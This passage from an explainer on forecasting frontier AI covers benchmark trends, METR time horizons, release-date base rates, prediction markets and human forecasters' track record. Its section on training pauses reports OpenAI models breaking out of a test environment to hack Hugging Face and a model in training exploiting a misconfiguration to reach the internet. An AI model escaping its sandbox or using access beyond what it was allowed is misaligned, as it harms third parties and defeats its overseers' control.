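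| Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 | 14 | 167.6 | −6.4 |
| OpenAI's internal version of the index since August 2025 | 16.4 | 170.6 | −3.4 |
| Line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 17.7 | 172.2 | −1.8 |

OpenAI's figure comes from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and nobody outside the company could have used it before it came out in November 2026. The last row gives the best forecast, but drawing a line through two models is a poor method. If GPT-5 had been an unusually strong release, the line would have been too steep and started too high.

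Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report of 4 November 2026 on moving the index to a Bayesian model. The change came five days before Claude Fable 5.2, so the 174 and the older slopes may not be on exactly the same scale. Anyone writing a question about the ECI should state which version counts.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the other scale that forecasters often extrapolate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. It then runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

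chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k·log₂(h/t))).

Here t is the length of the task, and k sets how fast the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on one model's curve: 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes. These imply k = 0.41, and the rest of the curve follows:

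| Length of task for a person | Claude Opus 4.5's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is very flat, so small errors in the success rate cause large errors in the time horizon. If Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded 5 percentage points more often on tasks around the middle of the curve, its time horizon would have been nearly 7 hours.

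The 50% is an average success rate across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's first paper on the subject, in March 2025, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. The latest figure, about 3.6 months, comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on METR's update of 20 November 2026.

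| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Estimates for a single year depend on a few models. For 2024, Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports a doubling time of three months, half of Greenblatt's figure.

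The seven-month trend soon gave forecasts that were much too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes in February 2025. By the time GPT-6 Astra came out eighteen months later, the best model would have had a horizon of about 6 hours if the trend had held. Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon had doubled every 3.4 months, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements, so the two horizons aren't strictly comparable.

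A forecast can be too low even when it starts from a recent model. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated in January that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, so the underestimate came from the trend's slow slope rather than an old starting point.

METR's 2025 paper also projected that models would reach a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. They would reach it in April 2027 if their horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours in September 2026.

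### When the tasks run out

METR can measure a model's time horizon well only if the model fails a fair number of tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing too few. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR stressed, in a comment that Lee quotes, that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

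Cotra gives two reasons for the noise besides the lack of failures. METR has far fewer long tasks than short ones, and it had to guess how long a person would take on many of the long ones. The estimate also depends on details of the fit. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 14 hours 30 minutes, and it fell to about 12 hours around the time METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March. A bet on whether the model would pass 14 hours could have been settled differently in February than a few weeks later.

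In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. To address the shortage of long tasks, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The new tasks extend the scale but make it depend more on those estimates. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are double the true times, the horizons based on them will be about double too.

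METR also added tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results don't yet form a trend that a forecaster can extend, but they provide a starting point for one.

A third approach compares models with people by money instead of time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed, and gave six models up to $10,000 a run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. Only GPT-5.5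 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real progress, of about 1% and 1.5% respectively.

This measure is harder to saturate because the budget can always grow. But it covers only one contest so far, and the estimate of human costs comes from two contributors and an AI model.

Some forecasters estimate the horizon from the ECI instead of from METR's tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, this implies a doubling every 4.3 months, close to METR's own recent figures. However, the rule comes from models that METR could measure, and forecasters now apply it to models too capable for METR to measure with its old tasks.

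### How well the method does in backtests

A forecaster can test extrapolation by fitting a trend to older models and checking it against newer ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of fitting the trend, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Each method started from either training compute or release date, and either predicted the benchmark score directly or first predicted one of two general measures of ability. One measure was the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The other was PC-1, a single number that captures most of the variation in benchmark scores.

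They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for record-setting models, in percentage points:

| Step between input and score | From training compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
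| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

For record-setting models, release date predicted scores better than compute did when the forecast used a general measure of ability as an intermediate step. This was true even though date was the worst of the four predictors when Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the scores of all the models, with an error of 14.6 points. The difference is probably because developers release weak models alongside strong ones, which makes date a much better guide to the best model's score than to an ordinary model's. The test included few record-setting models, so more data could easily change the ranking of the methods.

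A forecast with an error of 8 to 10 points can show whether models will soon near the maximum score on a benchmark, but it can't reliably tell whether a model will score 80% or 85%.

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they forecast that models in January 2026 would score 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best set-up anyone had built. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the two forecasts were 55% and 66%. The gap on SWE-bench Verified reflects the difference in existing scores, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with their simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. They did not account for the growing amount of computation that models use while answering, and warned that their forecasts might therefore be too low.

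In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which shape of trend predicts best. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Starting with four or five data points, it fitted each curve, predicted the results of models from the next six months, then added one more point and repeated the process. It ran the test on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own maths index, and an index from WeirdML, in which models get five attempts to write working machine-learning code.

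On the first three, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks with so few attempts and no outside tools. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so the test might have missed a break.

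Several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, so we can't tell from the backtest how fast scores are rising. This uncertainty hardly matters for the next model. If a line rises 14 points a year and a curve starts at the same pace but speeds up by 30% a year, they differ by half a point after six months and by 9 points after two years.

The backtest also makes the winning method look a little better than it is. Epoch AI chose to separate reasoning models from other models in 2026, when everyone knew how much the distinction had mattered. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess that it would matter.

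### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up in April 2024. The best models gained about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards. METR's time horizons show a smaller change, growing 40% faster from October 2024.

Extending the old slope from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have given a forecast of 139 for August 2025, but GPT-5 scored 150. Fitting the old data more carefully would not have prevented this error, because developers had since begun using much more reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering.

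The date of the bend looks odd, since OpenAI didn't release o1, its first reasoning model, until December 2024. A jump could explain it. If scores leap upwards and then rise faster, the old and new lines cross some time before the leap:

time before the leap = size of the leap / difference between the slopes.

The two trend lines rise 8 and 15 points a year, so a jump of 4.7 points in December would make them cross eight months earlier, in April. This fits Epoch AI's later finding that reasoning models brought a jump in scores and a steeper slope.

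### Did Anthropic speed up again in 2025?

METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. It measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. The main result, which Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

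Outsiders would have struggled to detect this break in public scores. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Zvi acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress leapt once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace.

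METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind that number. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez adds that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted.

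METR also warns that growth before the break may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's pretraining losses barely moved between June 2024 and February 2025, which suggests the same. A slow baseline inflates the ratio of the new pace to the old. If the pace rose from 10 points a year to 19, the ratio is 1.9, but compared with a normal pace of 13 it would be only 1.5.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues that each laboratory sped up once, at different times. The trend in OpenAI's pretraining losses changed slope in February 2026, which is at least consistent with this. Naam similarly thinks that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Suppose the best models improve by 14 points a year and a company starts 10 points behind them. If it catches up over the next year, it gains 24 points, 1.7 times the general pace, even though the best scores rise no faster than before.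 Its pace then falls back to 14 points a year.

Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, training compute.

Catching up probably isn't the whole explanation. It can bring a company level with the record but not past it, and Claude Fable 5.2 beat the general trend by 6 points. Still, one model doesn't establish a new slope. The choice of slope makes little difference to a forecast for the next six months. From 174 in November 2026, a slope of 14 points a year gives 181 in May 2027, while the average pace from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, about 19 points a year, gives 183.5.

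### Does the vertical axis mean anything?

Some critics think the trend that forecasters extrapolate measures very little. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's tasks are unlike real work. They are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalise mistakes or require the model to use a scarce resource sparingly. METR listed these differences itself. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers.

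METR describes its testers as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most from top universities. It accepts that its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project, and compares its testers to new hires or freelancers. For a forecaster, this error matters only if it changes with the length of the task. If every time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. The long tasks are more worrying because METR often has to guess their times.

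Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, rejects human working time as a measure of a task's difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he makes this objection while praising the care that went into METR's problems. METR rates one task, writing a payment-processing program, at 23 hours 37 minutes because experts took that long on average. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus adds that a 16-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR agrees that a software horizon doesn't carry over to other work. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

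Marcus also considers 50% a low bar, since users need reliable models. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short. That similarity over years does not hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at 50%, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as those of older models. Forecasts for a single release should therefore estimate the two horizons separately.

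Naam's criticism draws on the most data. He compares the charts with records of how models perform on real tasks inside AI companies. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear assignments and faulty tools. The horizons that forecasters derive from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts implied.

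The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* support him on the level of the horizon, but less clearly on its growth. From March to October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's logistic curve to each pair gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months, and in October it was about one eighteenth of GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon.

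Two points are barely enough to fit such a curve, and the March estimate extrapolates well beyond them. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. If they hand over harder work each month, the success rates will understate the models' progress.

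## When will the next model be released?

To extrapolate a score to the next model's release, a forecaster also has to forecast the release date. That date depends on when the developer finishes training, how long it tests the model and when it chooses to launch. Outsiders see very little of this until the last few weeks before release, so the gaps between past releases are usually the best place to start.

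### A base rate from OpenAI's releases

OpenAI numbers its models, which makes the gaps easy to count. After GPT-5 it released versions 5.1 to 5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra, so there were seven gaps in the 392 days from 7 August 2025 to 3 September 2026, or 56 days on average. If a release is equally likely on any day, then

chance within 30 days = 1 − e^(−30/average gap) = 1 − e^(−30/56) = 41%.

Most of those versions were small updates. Someone who only cares about bigger steps could instead count only the versions with whole or half numbers, such as GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release Sets New Market Expectations* (Miller, 2026) gives that model's release date.

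| Model | Released | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 259 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 133 |

These gaps average 184 days, which gives a 15% chance of a release in any 30 days. Counting only whole-number versions leaves two gaps, 877 days from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6, which give a chance of about 5%. The estimate therefore ranges from 5% to 41% depending on what counts as a new model, and a forecaster should decide that before working on the formula.

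The formula also ignores how long it has been since the last release. By 7 December 2026, 95 days had passed since GPT-6 Astra. All three gaps in the table lasted longer than 125 days, so none ended between day 95 and day 125. Three gaps are too few to justify a forecast of zero. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample, gives (0 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 20%. A probability of 15% to 20% therefore seems reasonable for the release of a GPT-6.5 or GPT-7 by 6 January 2027, before considering any news.

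### Training, testing and data centres

A forecaster who knows when pretraining began can estimate the release date by adding the expected length of each stage. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs last three or four months. Post-training and safety testing follow, and their length varies a lot. GPT-4 came out about seven months after it finished training.

Published totals of testing hours are of limited help in forecasting a release date, because the time testing takes also depends on the number of testers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) mentions 5,000 hours of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. If each tester worked 40 hours a week, that would take 25 people five weeks or 125 people one week.

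The opening date of a new data centre can rule out some early release dates, because a developer can't train on chips it doesn't have yet. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. But developers can get round this limit by spreading a run over several clusters. In a video quoted by Lockwood, OpenAI's chief system architect says the team did this for GPT-4.5 because no single cluster had enough computing power.

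Many models don't need a new site. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 100,000 of them perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. According to Jared Kaplan's disclosure, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The schedule for a model of this size depends more on when the company wants to start training than on when it has the capacity to do so.

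Even the developer may not know the release date. A member of the GPT-4.5 team recalled that the estimated finish on their status tracker was two years away at first and kept moving closer as they fixed problems during the training run.

### Statements, leaks and test versions

Executives' statements about release dates are fairly reliable when the release is days away, but much less so when it is months away. OpenAI promised paying users access to Astra within days, and the first of them got it a day later. xAI planned to launch Grok 5 in early 2026 but hadn't released it by 7 December.

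A company that promises a launch in days has finished the model, while one that promises a launch in six months is itself forecasting, often before the training run has ended. It may also want to impress investors or discourage customers from switching to a rival.

Evidence of a finished model tends to appear in public before the launch. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it tested the model on Chatbot Arena under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The names of unreleased versions also turn up in software that a company has already shipped. Such evidence usually appears only weeks before a launch, so it's valuable for forecasting whether a model will be released this month but nearly useless for forecasting next year's releases.

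### The long wait for GPT-5

GPT-5 came out almost two and a half years after GPT-4. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4's launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. A forecaster with no other information could have assumed that the wait would be as long as the previous one. GPT-4 came out 1,020 days after GPT-3, and another 1,020 days from 14 March 2023 is 28 December 2025. That is less than five months after GPT-5's actual release, a good result for a forecast made so far ahead.

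Reports from apparent insiders were less accurate. In March 2024, Business Insider's sources expected GPT-5 around mid-2024, more than a year before its release. In December 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 project, code-named Orion, was behind schedule.

On 12 February 2025, Altman announced that Orion would be released as GPT-4.5. He expected it within weeks and GPT-5 within months. GPT-4.5 came out 15 days later. OpenAI's staff explained in the video that they had treated each whole GPT number as a 100-fold increase, and had aimed for only a tenfold increase with GPT-4.5. Anyone who correctly forecast Orion's release but assumed it would be called GPT-5 would therefore have been wrong about when GPT-5 would be released.

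In April 2025 Altman changed the plan again. OpenAI would first release o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it had meant to fold into GPT-5, and GPT-5 a few months later. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 176 days after Altman had said in February that it was "months" away. It replaced GPT-4.5 and o3 as the default in ChatGPT, and free users were included in the rollout from the first day, so it was clearly a public release.

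Soon after GPT-5 came out, a small group on Metaculus forecast when GPT-6 would be released. Their median was eight months later than the actual launch, and the early end of their interval was two months too late. They had assumed a shorter gap than the one between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the actual gap was much shorter still.

### GPT-5.5 and Astra on the markets

A leak can quickly change a market's forecast of a release date. *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks* (Miller, 2026) reports that Polymarket's probability of a GPT-5.5 announcement by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from OpenAI's coding tool Codex. The odds rose from 1.8:1 to 13:1. If the leak caused the whole rise, traders thought the leak was about 7.5 times as likely if a launch was coming by the 23rd as if it wasn't. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

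The same launch pushed another market in the wrong direction. Orrery shows that the contract on GPT-6 being released by the end of September was at 57 cents on 25 April, two days after GPT-5.5 came out, down about 20 cents in a week. The traders' reasoning was sensible, since a company that has just launched a flagship often waits before launching another. The price had slipped to 43 cents by mid-August, and GPT-6 came out three weeks later.

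Few traders set those prices. On 25 April the contract's 24-hour trading volume was $141, and in June Struct counted 202 traders since the contract opened.

A busier market opened on 1 August, hours after OpenAI revealed that its next major model was called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, its highest risk level, and stepped up its security testing. By 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) was describing the launch as delayed. A few days later, Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026) gave Astra a 1% chance of release by 15 August, 13% by 31 August, 40% by 15 September, 78% by 30 September and 89% by 31 October. Interpolating between these prices gives a median release date of about 19 September.

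Astra and GPT-6 turned out to be the same model, but in mid-August traders priced them quite differently:

| Deadline | Astra released | GPT-6 released |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2026 | 13% | 11% |
| 30 September 2026 | 78% | 43% |

If Astra was the only candidate for GPT-6 in September, the second row implies that traders saw a 43/78 = 55% chance that a released Astra would count as GPT-6. OpenAI could have called it GPT-5.7 or Astra instead. A good part of the doubt about GPT-6's release date was therefore about what the model would be called. Some of the gap may instead exist because traders neglected the smaller market, and the August prices barely differ.

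The exact date depended on what counted as public access. The launch on 3 September didn't count under Polymarket's rules because it was limited to organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme. The rollout to Pro and Business subscribers on 4 September, about two weeks before the median, seems to have met the rules, since anyone could buy a subscription. A rule that required free access would have given a different result. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s most powerful AI model is now available* notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether free users would ever get Astra, and that they never got GPT-5.6 Sol.

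### Traders who know the date

Hundreds of people at a company may know a launch date before the public does, and they can easily profit from it on a prediction market. Someone who knew that GPT-5.5 was due by 23 April could have bought contracts at 64 cents and collected a dollar for each, a 56% return in about a week.

Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI* that companies are rushing to stop employees from betting on confidential information, and that bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI didn't say which markets or how much money was involved, so the case shows that insiders bet but doesn't establish that they moved prices in markets on model launches.

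Insiders make contract prices more accurate, but they also make trading riskier for everyone else. A price jump without public news to explain it is worth taking seriously, although a false rumour can cause the same jump. In the GPT-5.5 case, the Codex leak was public, so insider trading isn't needed to explain the price move.

Insiders probably influence prices most in popular markets and in the last few weeks before a release. The GPT-6 contract had about $2,700 on offer in April, so an insider who bought heavily would have driven the price up before making much money. Months before a release, the company often hasn't set a date. When OpenAI began its extra tests of Astra in August, its own staff couldn't have been sure how long the tests would take.

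### Why scaling trends don't give a date

A developer can use a scaling law to estimate the loss of a training run, but not to predict when the company will start the run, what it will call the model or whether it will sell it.

The names show how weak the connection is. Under the old convention of 100-fold steps, GPT-6 should have had 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, or about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At the speed assumed above, the 100,000 chips in Texas would take roughly 170 years to do that much computation. Either OpenAI now counts better algorithms towards the 100-fold steps or it has dropped the convention. Names also vary within ChatGPT, where the ordinary menu lists Astra as GPT-6 Pro, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*.

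A developer may also decide against releasing a model it has announced. Anthropic planned to launch Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that by November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, would say only that it would come "at some point". Anthropic had also removed mention of the model from its website, which a spokesperson called a marketing decision in a Bloomberg story quoted by Willison (2024). The next Opus model was Opus 4, released in May 2025. No trend in compute or benchmark scores would have predicted that Anthropic would skip a version, and a forecaster who divided 100% of the probability among release dates gave no probability to the model never being released.

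Business reasons can speed up or delay a launch. A company preparing to go public has a motive to show off a strong new model and an equally good motive to avoid an accident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic, both then preparing to go public, were choosing different safety measures and might therefore release models on different schedules.

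### Pauses and postponements

Until 2026, forecasters could mostly ignore the possibility that a leading company would pause training for safety reasons, but that year OpenAI did so twice in two months. After its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold. OpenAI wrote in a post that day that many Astra workloads would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems. Astra still came out less than three weeks later, so a pause in training doesn't necessarily delay a model that is nearly finished.

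The other pause began after a model in training exploited a wrong setting and reached the internet on 20 September. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI calling training without internet access "the responsible approach" given the state of alignment research and security. OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The new restrictions could take up more time than the pause did, because OpenAI had to build an offline copy of part of the web for its models to practise on.

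Anthropic's delay is longer, and no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would start pretraining its next flagship in January instead of November. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his reason, "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and adds that he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. Smaller research runs continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Zvi discusses the essay at length in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

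Forecasters can allow for a pause nobody has announced yet by mixing two forecasts. Suppose they give a model a 60% chance of release by some deadline if all goes well and 20% if there is a six-week delay, and they put the chance of such a delay at 30%. The combined forecast is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%.

Safety problems can delay a launch by months but can hardly bring one forward, so the range of possible dates should extend further on the late side. New rules could extend it more. Amodei proposes a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days during which a company couldn't use a much more powerful new model to improve its successors. OpenAI's recent versions came out 56 days apart on average, so this wait could slow the whole series of releases if many new versions counted as much more powerful.

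A rough forecast for Anthropic's next flagship can start from the announced schedule. If pretraining begins in mid-January and takes three to four months, and post-training and testing take another two to seven, the model will come out between mid-June and mid-December 2027. The two-month figure is a guess, and the seven-month figure comes from GPT-4. The forecast for the next Claude model of any kind should be much earlier, because Anthropic can keep improving and releasing models it has already pretrained.

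## How accurate have human forecasters been?

People badly underestimated language models' benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022. Forecasts for 2025 were much more accurate, but they came from people who followed AI closely, and a broader panel of experts still expected too little progress in 2026. Benchmarks provide the best evidence of human forecasters' accuracy because developers publish the scores.

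### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any model would have on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, a set of competition math problems, and MMLU tested language, and the other two tested computer vision. Between 60 and 70 people took part on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy.

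| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the intervals had been right and the four results independent, the chance of two or more results falling outside them would have been about 5%. The forecasters hadn't expected MATH to pass 50% until 2025.

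The size of the MATH error was partly due to luck. Google published its Minerva result on the day of the deadline, raising the record from about 7% to 50.3%. A day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasts for later years were also far too low. The forecasters predicted 21% for June 2023, when the record was 69.6%, and 52% for June 2025, by which time models had scored over 97% on a 500-problem subset.

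Low pay may have made the forecasts worse, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide an interval people could enter. But Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong track record, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were surprisingly high. In July 2022 he published his own forecasts for the following June, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in*. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, which GPT-4 set, was at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did slightly better than him. Hypermind's did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside the range they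 expected. Their median MMLU forecast in July had been 72.5%, which Steinhardt had publicly called too low because combining two published methods should already give 74.2%.

Forecasters had an advantage in the second round because they knew about Minerva and could start from 50% instead of 7%. Two benchmarks are also too few to rank forecasters with much confidence.

### The Persuasion Tournament

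The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which compared experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics with superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record on questions of all kinds. The participants made forecasts, tried to persuade each other, and then revised their answers. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known outcomes.

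The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
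| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. The four errors were related, because the same improvements in how models reason helped on several of the tests. A forecaster who missed those improvements would have been wrong on most of the questions.

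Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, for which predicting little change is a good strategy. Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

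Some of the experts' lead on AI probably came from hearing about new results earlier. Minerva appeared around the time first-round forecasts were due. In that round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had already scored. They raised their forecasts in the final round, but these were still too low.

Their intervals also look too narrow. A result should exceed a 95th percentile only 5% of the time. In August 2023, with another year of information, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH record would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that the MMLU record would. They gave a 15% chance that the MATH record would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU.

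### AI Digest's survey for 2025

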